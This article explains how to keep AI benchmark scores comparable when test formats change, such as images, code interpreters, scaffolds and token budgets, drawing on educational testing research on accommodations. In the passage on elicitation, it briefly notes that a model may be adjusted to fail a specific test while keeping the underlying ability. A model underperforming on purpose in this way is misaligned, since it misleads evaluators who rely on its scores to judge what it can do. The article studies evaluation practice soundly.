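# Keeping AI evaluation results comparable when test formats must change

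## What makes scores from two versions of a test comparable

Developers, outside evaluators and governments find out what an AI model can do largely by giving it benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Eventually, the way a benchmark is given has to change. The questions may be shown as pictures instead of typed text, the model may gain or lose a code interpreter, or an engineer may rewrite the scaffold, the software around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and controls when it stops. These are all changes to the test's administration conditions, meaning everything about how it is given except the questions themselves. Any such change is a format change, and after one, evaluators need to know whether the new scores are comparable with the old ones.

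Researchers in educational measurement have worked on the same problem for decades, because schools and admissions bodies give altered versions of their tests to students with disabilities and students still learning the test's language. Little published work connects this research to AI evaluation, so applying its methods to AI systems rests, for now, more on argument than on established practice.

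*Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, November 2026) tested Google's model Gemma4-31B on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions, once as text and once as pictures of the same text. The model got 76.1 percent right from text and 66.0 percent from pictures, a difference of about twenty questions. If a government had set 70 percent as the bar for graduate-level command of science, the model would pass on text and fail on pictures, even though its knowledge of science was the same in both tests.

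Gemma4-31B may have misread the pictures. Lau and colleagues checked for this in four smaller models on an easier mathematics benchmark. Each model first transcribed the picture and then answered from its own transcription, which brought its score back to within about two points of its text score. So those models could read the questions, and researchers disagree about why they did worse on the pictures. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a tendency to skip step-by-step work when the input is an image, while *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to weak perception. We can't tell from Gemma4-31B's two scores alone how much of the lower one reflects its ability in science and how much reflects its handling of pictures.

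### Target skills and access skills

Testing specialists would begin with the construct, the "concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure", such as a skill or a body of knowledge. This definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, as quoted in Rodriguez and Thurlow's *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (2025). Three US professional associations jointly publish the Standards as the field's rulebook. The current edition dates from 2014, and in June 2024 the associations named a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024).

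Doing well on a test takes skills beyond the construct it is meant to measure. Lovett's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* gives the example of a psychometrics exam. Students must be able to calculate a standard error of measurement, which is a target skill, one the examiner wants to measure. They must also see the page, stay attentive for the whole session and fill in small circles with a pencil. These are access skills, which everyone needs to take the test but nobody is interested in measuring. They depend on requirements the examiner could change, for example by having students answer with a keyboard instead of filling in circles.

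A skill that one test is meant to measure may be only an access skill in another, needed to take the test but not part of what it measures. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004), a report on altered tests in US schools, classifies the skills used in the mathematics and reading tests of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a long-running US survey of what students know. Its chapter *Articulating Validation Arguments* treats comprehending written text as an access skill in the mathematics test and a target skill in the reading test. The status of decoding, or turning printed letters into words, is unclear because the framework for the reading test does not specify whether it is part of the construct.

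That omission matters as soon as someone wants to change the format. The chapter gives the example of Sue, a hypothetical fourth-grader with poor eyesight. Reading the passage aloud to her removes an obstacle if decoding is an access skill, but it does some of the test for her if decoding is part of the target. No amount of data on Sue's scores can settle whether decoding is part of the target, because that depends on what the test is for.

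For AI models, reading text from images can likewise be an access skill or a target skill, depending on the benchmark. GPQA Diamond tests science, so reading is an access skill there, and points lost to misreading make the score a less accurate measure of science ability. On a benchmark for processing scanned invoices, reading would be a target skill, and the score should reflect those lost points.

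Lovett calls the contamination construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from anything other than the construct. It can lower a score, as poor eyesight does, or raise it, as a lucky guess or a passage the student already knows does. In AI evaluations, Sun and colleagues found that the font alone could shift accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and a model trained on the test questions may score well without having the skill.

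### From standardised tests to accommodations

Test makers first tried to keep irrelevant differences from affecting scores by testing everyone the same way. *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"*, by DePascale and Gong, describes how twentieth-century programmes held content, administration and scoring fixed, so that a gap between two students' scores was unlikely to come from differences in timing or marking. NAEP has followed an adage that Tindal (2025) repeats in *Rethinking "Standardization" for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*: "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure." An AI evaluator who uses the same prompt template and scaffold for every model on a leaderboard is following the same rule.

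The rule kept many students from being tested. Before federal laws of the 1990s and early 2000s required states to include all students, states commonly left out 15 to 20 percent, including most students with disabilities. Rodriguez and Thurlow describe how these students came to be included. In the 1980s, researchers studied university admissions tests given in braille, in large type and with extra time. In 1997, Congress required students with disabilities to take part in state and district tests, with altered conditions where appropriate. NAEP began to study such changes in 1996 and offered them in every subject by 2002.

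This reflected a changed view of whether identical test conditions make scores comparable. A student with low vision who gets the same standard-print page as everyone else has a much harder task. According to a passage in the Standards that Tindal quotes, changing the procedure for some test takers can make scores more comparable, as long as validity and reliability do not suffer. Haertel, a measurement researcher whom the National Research Council cites, described the ideal change as one that removes a particular impediment and leaves the test taker in the same position as a typical examinee under standard conditions. Practice falls short of this ideal, and the Council warns that a change may overcorrect or undercorrect.

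The 2014 Standards therefore classify format changes by whether they alter the construct being tested. Barbara Plake, a co-chair of the committee that wrote the edition, explained the distinction at its launch briefing, whose slides share the book's title (Camara, 2014, *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*). An accommodation keeps the intended construct and yields scores comparable to those from the unaltered test. A modification changes the construct, and its scores may not be comparable. Under the Standards, accommodated scores should be comparable enough to pool with the rest, which on a leaderboard would mean listing both in one column without a note marking the difference.

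DePascale and Gong report little debate over braille or large print, but intense debate over reading a reading test aloud or allowing a calculator in the no-calculator section of a mathematics test. Lovett objects that nobody generally knows in advance whether a given change keeps scores comparable, so the two labels are hard to apply in practice. That seems right, and it is a reason to call a change an "accommodation" only once there is evidence that it keeps scores comparable, and a "format change" until then.

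US states usually sort test accommodations into four kinds. Each has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation, though the pairing is an analogy and doesn't come from any testing standard.

| Kind | For students | For AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Large print, braille, a test read aloud | Questions as images instead of text, reworded or translated prompts |
| Response | A scribe, a laptop, a calculator | Free text instead of multiple choice, a required output format, a code interpreter |
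| Setting | A private room, a small group | A different scaffold, system prompt or test environment |
| Timing | Extra time, added breaks | A larger token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write before a task ends), more attempts |

The setting row fits worst because a quiet room does little besides remove distraction, whereas a new scaffold may simultaneously change how questions appear, which tools run and when the attempt ends. Tools also fit awkwardly. Lovett lists the calculator under response format, but a model with a code interpreter may no longer do the arithmetic that the benchmark's makers wanted to measure.

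### Same construct, equal difficulty, equal precision

According to the National Research Council, the comparability of two test versions depends on whether they measure the same construct and, if so, whether they are equal in difficulty and precision.

Two versions of a test must measure the same construct before adjusting for difficulty can make their scores comparable. Statistical methods can often correct for unequal difficulty. If version B is five points harder for everyone, for example, adding five points to each version B score removes the difference. DePascale and Gong warn that when the constructs differ, the statistical procedures will still produce results, but those results will not be comparable scores.

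Precision describes how much a score would vary if an evaluator repeated the test with other questions of the same sort. The standard error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a proportion correct *p* on *n* questions. At 76 percent correct, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and a 50-question short form would give about 6. The short form could measure the same construct at the same average difficulty and still be too imprecise to distinguish two models that the full version distinguishes.

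Comparing averages answers neither question. A higher score after a format change may mean that the new format removed an obstacle, or that it does some of the work the test is meant to measure. Equal averages can hide a change that helps some test takers and hurts others. In 2004 the Council complained that in much of the research on accommodations, researchers had checked whether scores changed but seldom whether people could still draw the same conclusions from them.

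How similar the scores from two versions must be depends on the conclusion an evaluator wants to draw. The strictest standard is that scores be interchangeable, meaning that a student would receive the same score on either version and either score could serve every intended purpose. Equating, the strictest method of relating two tests, aims for interchangeable scores, and its formal requirements include that both tests measure the same construct with equal reliability. Comparable scores in the broader sense only have to support the same stated conclusion. For example, two tests might classify the same students as ready for college while giving them different scores.

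Two versions of a test can agree on which model is best without giving interchangeable scores. Lau and colleagues report GPQA Diamond scores for three larger models, which were given the questions as text and as pictures. Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 82.0 from text and 77.8 from pictures, Gemma4-31B scored 76.1 and 66.0, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 73.9 and 65.6. The Gemini model did best on both versions, but second place is less certain because Gemma's lead over Qwen shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.4. Neither version can replace the other as a measure of how much science a model gets right, and since the losses range from 4.2 to 10.1 points, no single correction turns picture scores into text scores.

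DePascale and Gong describe a test given under strict time limits with few accommodations, and the same test given with ample time and many accommodations. Scores from one version are probably not comparable with scores from the other. Within either version, whether scores are comparable depends on what someone wants to conclude about the students, so neither version is automatically the comparable one. Much the same applies to two AI laboratories with different testing rules.

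### Where the analogy with students holds and fails

This reasoning is about how well a test fits a claim. It does not depend on who takes the test, so it should also apply to AI systems, although some of the customs and statistics used with it will not.

An evaluator can give an AI model both versions of a test, in any order and as often as the budget allows, because a model that starts each run with an empty context carries nothing over from earlier runs. Students remember questions, get tired and learn from practice, so whether a student would have received the same score on the other version usually has to be inferred. Lau and colleagues ran each of their mathematics comparisons three times. This advantage over testing students shrinks if the scaffold keeps a memory between runs or the provider updates the model halfway through.

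It is harder to establish that a model needs an accommodation. Lovett holds that standard conditions should be the default and that students should show specific evidence of need before receiving an accommodation. The standard in US disability law is an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity compared with the general population. A model has no diagnosis, and there is no general population of models to compare its vision with. The nearest substitute is to measure the access skill directly. Lau and colleagues' control did this with a transcription step, on which the four smaller models scored between 90 and 97 percent.

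Lovett would also ask whether the deficit can be changed and, if so, would consider treating it before altering the test. AI developers have that option, since both Lau and colleagues and Sun and colleagues narrowed the gap between pictures and text by further training. But retraining produces a different model, and the original model's scores can't be assumed to apply to it.

A more serious problem is that methods from educational testing often assume a large sample of students who answer independently. There are few models, and many descend from common ancestors or learn from overlapping data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models shared more errors. Thirty models may therefore provide much less information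 than thirty students. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) questions whether a "population" of language models is a sound idea at all, partly because its membership keeps changing. On that view, there is no stable population to which results from a sample of models could generalise.

Using values from human test data is riskier still. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving human tests to AI, points out that question difficulties estimated from people's answers may not hold for a language model, and that the trait the test measures in people may have no equivalent in the model. This matters less when an evaluator compares two formats of a benchmark using the models' own answers, but the evaluator still can't assume that extra time or larger print will affect a model as it affected students.

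The remaining difference is that a scaffold may be part of the test taker, while an exam room is not part of the student. A customer may buy, or a regulator may worry about, a whole system that combines a model, a scaffold and tools. If a claim is about the model, the scaffold is an administration condition and changing it is a format change, but if the claim is about the system, changing the scaffold changes the test taker.

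Designers of English tests for university applicants must now decide whether to allow AI, because students write with AI help once they arrive. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) argues that a total ban keeps scores strongly comparable but may leave out part of what academic communication now involves, while unrestricted access makes scores hard to interpret. The paper's middle course is to give every candidate the same assistant inside the test platform. Evaluators comparing AI models can similarly run them all in the same scaffold, but this doesn't work for evaluating a finished product, because its scaffold is part of what they are testing.

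## Stating the claim and judging whether the change affects it

Before changing a test's format, an evaluator should write one sentence stating what the scores are supposed to show. The sentence has to name what the score describes and what someone will compare it with. Two examples are "Model A knows more graduate-level science than model B" and "no user could get model A to complete more than half of these hacking tasks". It is best to write the sentence before any new scores arrive, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever claim the scores support.

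### What the score describes

Many benchmark scores describe how a model performs under fixed conditions. For example, it might answer 76 percent of the questions correctly with a particular prompt and settings. Such a score implies little about how the model would do with a better prompt.

People worried about misuse usually want to know the most a model can do. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, explained in guidelines from March 2024 why testing a model as it comes is not enough. Someone may steal the model and train it further, and users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted the model so that it fails the particular test but keeps most of the underlying ability. Evaluators therefore change the prompts, tools or budget until the model performs as well as it can, a process called elicitation.

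A score can also describe a deployed system. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write a system's behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* the scaffold and *C* the context of use. They imagine two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction straight away, while the other has a scaffold that makes it ask about the patient's medications and allergies first. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both. The effect of a scaffold also varies between models. In an experiment with three models, a scaffold meant to help users check answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged.

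### What the score is compared with

The comparison may be with another model, an earlier version, a threshold or people, and each calls for holding different things constant.

The old conditions matter most for a comparison over time, but an evaluator can't always keep them. NAEP moved its mathematics and reading tests to tablets in 2017, and Tindal reports that the tablets broke down, became outdated and eventually went out of production.

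A threshold depends on the conditions under which it was set. DePascale and Gong describe panels that set passing scores by judging whether a borderline student would answer each question correctly. These judgments depend partly on how hard the panels expect students to try, and they expect more effort when graduation is at stake. Applying the same passing score to a test with no stakes is therefore risky. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it set a danger threshold from runs with a small token budget and later tested models with a large one.

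Comparisons between models and people depend on what the people were allowed to use. If the people worked by hand under a time limit, a model that uses a computer has done a different task.

### How one change can suit one claim and ruin another

In 2025 MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions, gave xAI's Grok 4 the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs. Most of the model's initial responses gave a final answer without justification. xAI then suggested a short prompt it had used in training, and MathArena reran the test with it. Grok 4 scored 12 percent in one run and 21 percent in the other, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a report that xAI commissioned.

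Grok 4's score with the new prompt could not be used to rank it against models that had received only the standard prompt, because only Grok 4 had been given its own prompt. The change did not affect the claim that Grok 4 did badly on the Olympiad. Both scores were low, and even with the new prompt the model earned no more than 3 of 7 points on any attempt. The second run was better evidence for a claim about the most Grok 4 could do.

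The claim also determines which of DePascale and Gong's two versions of a test is suitable. One is strictly timed with few accommodations, and the other allows ample time and many accommodations. The strict version suits the claim that students can do routine algebra quickly, since slow students could look fluent if they had ample time. The flexible version is better for claiming only that students have learned the algebra, because strict timing would make slow students seem not to know it. US states came to prefer longer sessions when they began testing students against content standards. Strict timing was as consistent as before, but it no longer suited the claim because officials believed the standards did not cover speed. Some states scheduled 50 or 100 percent more time than the vast majority of students needed, and Massachusetts let students work until the end of the school day.

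### Identical conditions or best elicitation

When a claim compares models, the evaluator must decide whether to give them all the same prompt and settings or to find what works best for each. *Best Practice* (July 2026) offers official guidance on this choice. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

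The Network separates scoring from generation. Models should always be scored with the same criteria, grading guides and graders, because otherwise a gap between two models may come from the scoring. Generation covers the prompts and settings used to produce answers, and how strictly to standardise these depends on the goal. Evaluators who want to learn what a model is capable of need a prompt that works well for that model, while those interested in everyday reliability need to check that the test settings let the model perform as it would in practice. The guidance is for automatically graded tests of models. It doesn't cover agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, although the Network expects many of the same practices to apply to them.

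*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a public collection of evaluations whose maintainers tested every model under identical conditions, without elicitation. They did this for consistency, because there are far too many possible prompts and scaffolds to search them all. It also prevents a model from scoring higher just because its testers worked harder on it. The maintainers concede that a shared prompt may still favour some models.

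Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, show that giving every model the same prompt can affect how the models rank. They tested five models from 2024 on eight datasets, first with one standard prompt and then with instructions that software had tuned for each model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model that ranked first with the standard prompt lost its place to an open model with only 8 billion parameters. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.23, which means only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. However, the ranking barely changed on a task of sorting user requests into three categories.

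These results suggest that a shared prompt is a poor guide to which model is best for a task, but they probably overstate how unstable rankings are. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the tuning to see how much its results varied, and with five models a small change in score can reorder several pairs. The study also left out reasoning models.

The case for using the best elicitation methods is strongest when the claim is about whether a model is dangerous, because a poor prompt could make a dangerous model look safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to list their elicitation methods, on the grounds that only the best available methods reveal the upper end of what a model can do.

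Best elicitation makes the final score less precise, however. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score will overstate the model's ability, so the Network recommends using separate questions for each. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave between 40 and 59 of the 198 questions for the final score and roughly double the standard error, though the loss would matter less on a larger benchmark.

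Tuning the prompt separately for each model can make test conditions differ, since one model may get more effort than another. Sadjoli and colleagues addressed this by using the same tuning software, helper model and number of steps for every model, while letting the prompts vary. Tindal discusses a similar idea for NAEP, which is to standardise the experience of taking the test instead of keeping everything the same.

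Identical conditions are clearly right for a claim about how models respond to one particular prompt, and best elicitation is clearly right for a claim about the most a model can do. The ordinary leaderboard claim, that one model is more capable than another, is harder. Equal tuning effort for each model seems fairer than identical conditions here, but an evaluator who has the resources should run both comparisons, because if they produce the same order, the choice between them doesn't affect the ranking. The wording of the claim should then match the method. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests "controlled common-prompt comparison" when every model gets an identical prompt, and "operational checkpoint comparison" when each gets the prompt template built for it.

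### Sorting the skills

Once the claim is settled, the next step is to list the skills the test requires and mark each as a target skill or an access skill. In 1994 the measurement researcher S. E. Phillips proposed five questions to ask before altering a test for someone, and Lovett teaches an updated version. One of the questions is whether the change would compromise the measurement of target skills. To answer it, an evaluator breaks each task into steps and asks the test's developers and the users of its scores which steps matter. If the change is extra time on a health-care certification exam, for example, the evaluator asks them whether the exam should measure speed.

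The evaluator then asks what the new format does to each skill. The format may supply the skill, as a human reader supplies decoding when reading a passage aloud. It may remove the need for the skill, as large print removes the need for sharp eyesight. Or it may require a new skill, as an on-screen equation editor requires students to learn the editor. If the format supplies a target skill or removes the need for one, the scores no longer support the old claim. If it does this only to access skills, the change may be an accommodation, and the evaluator has reason to test whether it is. New access skills are easy to overlook. DePascale and Gong consider unfamiliar tools almost always a serious threat to comparability, because two students with equal knowledge can then get different scores.

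METR sorts the failures of AI agents in a similar way. It calls a failure spurious if the cause is unrelated to underlying ability and a simple fix would work on almost any task, as when a bug cuts off the instructions. It recommends that evaluators fix these failures even during the final test. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, should count against the model if it persists after earlier attempts at elicitation. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task may cause problems on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested experimentally whether failures fall neatly into these groups.

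Lovett cautions that a score obtained with help on access skills may not predict performance where that help is unavailable. A change that is fine for a claim about knowledge can therefore still mislead an employer.

### A calculator and a code interpreter

A calculator does the work that a long division test is meant to measure. Tindal and Ketterlin-Geller (2004), in *Research on Mathematics Test Accommodations Relevant to NAEP Testing*, conclude that calculators cannot be allowed on tests of computation but can be allowed on questions about methods in statistics and probability. They suggest dividing a test into sections so that each can have its own calculator rule.

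Higher scores don't show whether a test should allow calculators. In a small study, *Evaluating Calculators as Accommodations for Secondary Students With Disabilities*, middle-school students with disabilities generally earned more points on computation tests when they had and used calculators. Scores would rise whether the calculator removed an obstacle or did the arithmetic being tested. According to the Institute on Community Integration's *Accommodations Toolkit*, the District of Columbia allows calculators even in non-calculator sections for students whose disability severely limits basic calculation. If such a section is meant to test arithmetic, a score earned with a calculator can't measure that skill, even when there are good reasons to allow the device.

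On a word-problem test, the target skill is working out what to calculate, and arithmetic is an access skill. A calculator does the arithmetic but adds another access skill, because students must know when it is worth using. Tindal and Ketterlin-Geller describe a study by Cohen and Kim in which one analysis flagged 12 questions whose difficulty changed when students could use calculators. Eight of them became harder. So even where arithmetic is only an access skill, the evaluator has to consider each question separately.

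A code interpreter does the same arithmetic, but it can also replace the reasoning that a problem calls for. One problem in the 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, is to count the ordered triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. A contestant working by hand needs number theory, but a short script can check all 387 million triples. Epoch AI argues that readers should disregard AIME scores obtained with Python, because the problems were written for people working by hand. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* (2025) gives a score of 99.5 percent for o4-mini with Python, and acknowledges that a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. OpenAI also warns against comparing such scores with those of models without tools.

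GSM8K's word problems need only simple arithmetic, so an interpreter mostly adds access skills to what the test requires. The model has to write code that runs and call the tool correctly, and one that is bad at those might score lower with the interpreter than without it.

The sorting changes again if the claim is about a product that includes Python. Calculating by hand is then no longer a target skill, and METR lists it as a bad habit for an agent to do mental arithmetic that code could have handled. The 99.5 percent would fairly describe such a product's performance on the AIME, although the problem about cubes would no longer be hard.

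### Evidence for each claim and change

DePascale and Gong accept that expert judgement may be enough to approve a small change, such as shortening a test by one point, but they want data on its effects afterwards. Larger changes need evidence before anyone applies the old claim to the new scores. The entries below follow from the claims and skills involved and don't come from a published standard.

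| Claim | Text to images | Adding a code interpreter | New scaffold | Larger token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A beats model B | Both models tested in both formats, with the same order | The same, plus a judgement that code does not supply a target skill | Both models tested in both scaffolds, with the same order | Both models tested at both budgets, with the same order |
| A new version beats the old one | Old version retested on images | Old version retested with the interpreter | Old version retested in the new scaffold | Old version retested at the larger budget |
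| A model stays below a danger threshold | A check that misread images are not lowering the score | A threshold that still fits a model with tools | Signs that the new scaffold elicits at least as much as the old | Scores that have levelled off, or a budget as large as a misuser could afford |
| A product reaches a stated level | Images like those that users send | The same interpreter as in the product | The product's own scaffold | The product's own budget |
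| A model matches people | People's results on the same images, or evidence that the model reads them without trouble | People's results with a computer | A check that the scaffold gives no help that people lacked | A reason for treating this budget as the counterpart of people's time limit |

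## Running an experiment on the old and new formats

The most direct way to measure how a format change affects scores is to give the test in both formats and compare the results. Educational researchers usually do this with two groups, one that the change should help and one that should not need it. Each group takes the test in both formats, which gives four average scores, so this is called a two-by-two design.

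In *The Validity of Oral Accommodation in Testing*, Weston (2002) used the design to study the effect of reading a mathematics test aloud. Sixty-five fourth-graders with learning disabilities and 54 without each took two matched forms of a test based on NAEP questions, one on paper and one with a teacher reading out the questions and answer choices. Weston varied the order of the two conditions and which form was read aloud, so that the effect of practice or a slightly easier form would not be mistaken for an effect of the reading.

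| Group | Paper | Read aloud | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning disabilities | 8.7 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| No disabilities | 13.3 | 14.3 | 1.0 |

### The interaction hypothesis and differential boost

According to the interaction hypothesis, a good accommodation raises the scores of students who need it and leaves other students' scores about the same. In statistics, two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other, and here the effect of the format depends on the group. For example, if reading a test aloud only removes an obstacle, it should do little for students who already read well. Giving this help to only some students seems unfair if it helps everyone.

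Weston's results don't fit this hypothesis, because both groups gained. But the pupils with disabilities gained 0.64 standard deviations while the other group gained 0.31, and a difference that large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.019). That meets a weaker criterion called differential boost, which allows both groups to gain as long as the target group gains more. In *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores* (2009), Cawthon, Ho and colleagues trace the idea to Phillips, who also proposed the five questions that Lovett teaches.

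Sireci, Li and Scarpati defend the weaker criterion in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, arguing that when a change helps everyone, the standard conditions may be too strict for everyone. Lovett advises examiners who find that a change helps everyone to ask again whether it helps with a skill the test is meant to measure. If it doesn't, Lovett advises them to consider offering it to all test takers.

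Researchers have not applied the two criteria consistently. The National Research Council lists Weston's study as one that found the interaction, even though both groups gained. Two years earlier, the council's *Reporting Test Results for Students with Disabilities and English-Language Learners* (2002) described an experiment on packages of accommodations by Stephen Elliott's group at the University of Wisconsin. Students with disabilities gained 0.88 standard deviations and other students gained 0.44, but the conclusion was that there was no interaction. In both experiments the target group gained about twice as much as the other, so anyone counting the studies that found an interaction needs to check which criterion each one used.

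### What the experiments found

In their review for the Council, Sireci and colleagues started from more than 150 papers and found 38 studies with empirical analysis, 26 on students with disabilities and 12 on English learners. The Council tabulated 14 experiments from the disability studies. The interaction appeared in six of them, appeared in part in two, and did not appear in the other six.

In four of the six failures, the change didn't help the students with disabilities it was meant for. In the other two, students with and without disabilities both gained, which could mean that the standard conditions were too strict or that the change helped with a target skill.

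The most common result in the experiments Sireci and colleagues reviewed was that both groups gained, but the target group gained more. They concluded that the strict hypothesis was "on shaky ground". They also found that a narrower gap between groups can mislead. In one study of simplified English, the gap between English learners and native speakers shrank mainly because the native speakers did worse. An evaluator should therefore report all four averages, not just the change in the gap.

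Tindal summarises several later reviews that pool results across studies, but they did not settle the matter. Gregg and Nelson (2012) found that extra time raised scores by 0.90 standard deviations for students with learning disabilities and by 0.66 for other students. Another review found gains of 0.13 and 0.08 from reading mathematics tests aloud, with no evidence of a differential boost. Accommodations for English learners raised their scores by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, but the effect varied greatly between studies.

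Fewer researchers now run such comparisons. The National Center on Educational Outcomes (NCEO) at the University of Minnesota publishes a yearly review, *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations*. The latest edition covers 13 studies from 2024. Six compared scores, and only three of those included students both with and without disabilities. Most of the 13 looked at how people use accommodations and what they think of them. In the edition covering 2023, NCEO had already called for more work on whether scores are comparable.

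Large datasets from digital tests can't fully replace experiments. One of the 2024 studies examined how thousands of eighth-graders used text-to-speech in NAEP's 2017 mathematics test. English learners who used it did better on the questions, as did students with disabilities who used it and had extra time. But students chose when to turn it on, so those who used it may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were trying.

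### Why an interaction does not prove validity

The Council uses a spelling test to show what is wrong with relying on the interaction hypothesis. Suppose a class writes down words that the teacher reads out. A week later the students take an equally hard test, but this time they may ask for a dictionary. English learners improve and native speakers do not, exactly as the hypothesis predicts, yet a student who looks up a word is no longer showing that they can spell it.

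The native speakers did not improve, perhaps because they were already close to full marks or were reluctant to ask for a dictionary. Neither reason has anything to do with whether the second test measures spelling.

The same could happen with AI models. On an arithmetic benchmark, a code interpreter might add 30 points to the scores of weak models and nothing to the scores of models already near 100 percent. This would be a clear interaction, even though the interpreter would be doing the arithmetic.

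### Checking against an outside measure

The Council recommends a stronger check, which is to test whether scores from both versions relate in the same way to another measure of the construct. For university admissions tests, the obvious choice is later grades. Researchers used grades to show that very long time limits had probably inflated some students' SAT scores.

An evaluator should check that both formats have the same correlation with the outside measure, and that a given score predicts the same result on that measure in both formats. The correlation alone isn't enough because if a new format adds ten points to every score, the correlation stays the same, but a score of 70 indicates less ability than before.

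Weston asked teachers to rate each pupil on 33 mathematical operations and rank their pupils in mathematics. If reading aloud removed an irrelevant obstacle, the read-aloud scores should have agreed with the teachers' ratings better than the paper scores did. According to the Council, Weston found slight support for this prediction.

Weston also tested whether poor reading had been holding scores down. If it had, the weakest readers should have gained the most, whether or not they had a disability. Among pupils with learning disabilities, weaker readers tended to gain more (the correlation between reading score and gain was −0.30). The other pupils showed no clear pattern, but few of them were weak readers. This is modest evidence about why scores rose, which the four averages alone can't explain.

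Good outside measures are hard to find in schools. Teachers' ratings and grades are fairly unreliable, so when a test score agrees poorly with them, the problem may be the test or the outside measure. The outside measure may also be less accurate for one group. In the admissions research, even earlier grades predicted later grades less well for students with disabilities.

For AI systems there are at least three candidates:

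- scores on another benchmark of the same skill, in a format nobody disputes
- experts' grades for longer answers, given without knowing which model wrote them
- results from real work, such as how often a project's maintainers accept a model's code

All three have weaknesses. If the other benchmark is in text, its results will tend to agree with those from the text version of the test, partly because both depend on how well a model handles text. A measure whose format differs from both versions is better, as are several measures in different formats. Performance on real work depends on the scaffold and on many skills besides the one being tested.

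Evaluators also have few models to compare. If a benchmark and an outside measure correlate at 0.8 across ten models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats related models as independent. An evaluator could detect a difference between two formats this way only if it were very large.

One way around this is to look for an outside measure within a single model. For each science question, the evaluator could write several others that depend on the same fact or method, and ask them in a format the model handles well. If the old and new formats are comparable, right answers in each should predict success on the related questions equally well. If right answers in the new format are worse predictors, that format may be letting the model succeed without the knowledge. If the model often fails a question in the new format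 but gets the related ones right, the format is probably keeping it from showing what it knows. This approach gives hundreds of comparisons from one model, but it adapts the Council's reasoning and would itself need testing.

### Running the experiment on AI models

The experiment is easier with models than with students because a model that keeps no memory between runs can answer the same questions in both formats, so the evaluator doesn't need matched forms. The evaluator should alternate between the formats instead of finishing one before starting the other, so that an update by the provider doesn't affect only one format.

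An evaluator can form the two groups by sorting models by a measured access skill, such as how accurately they transcribe text from pictures. Before running the experiment, the evaluator can predict that larger print will mainly help the models that transcribe poorly.

An interaction also means something different when every model gets the new format. Schools give an accommodation to some students and hope it helps them in particular. A benchmark's maintainers usually switch all models to the new format, and the most convenient result for ranking them is that every score moves by the same amount. An interaction is a sign that the order may change, but it isn't enough to tell whether the new format removed an obstacle for some models or created one for others.

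Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both formats, with these results:

| | Solved in new format | Not solved in new format |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in old format** | 106 | 14 |
| **Not solved in old format** | 30 | 50 |

The model solves 120 questions in the old format and 136 in the new one, so its score rises from 60 to 68 percent. The gain comes entirely from the 44 questions on which the formats disagree. If *b* is the number solved only in the new format, *c* the number solved only in the old one and *n* the total, the standard error of the gain is:

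√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(44 − 1.28) / 200 ≈ 0.033

The gain is therefore 8 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.6 to 14.4. If the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would have been −1.4 to 17.4, and the evaluator could not have told whether there was any gain. To compare the gains of two models, the evaluator can subtract one model's gain from the other's on each question and calculate an interval for the average difference.

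Some of the 44 disagreements may not be due to the format, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. To measure this noise, the evaluator runs the old format again. Suppose 22 of the 200 questions switch between solved and unsolved. If the new format is equally noisy, this noise alone would produce about 22 disagreements, half of the 44 observed.

The interval of 1.6 to 14.4 already allows for this noise, but averaging several runs would make it narrower. With five runs in each format and the same average gain, the interval would be about 3.1 to 12.9. Unlimited runs would narrow it only to about 3.5 to 12.5, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 200 questions.

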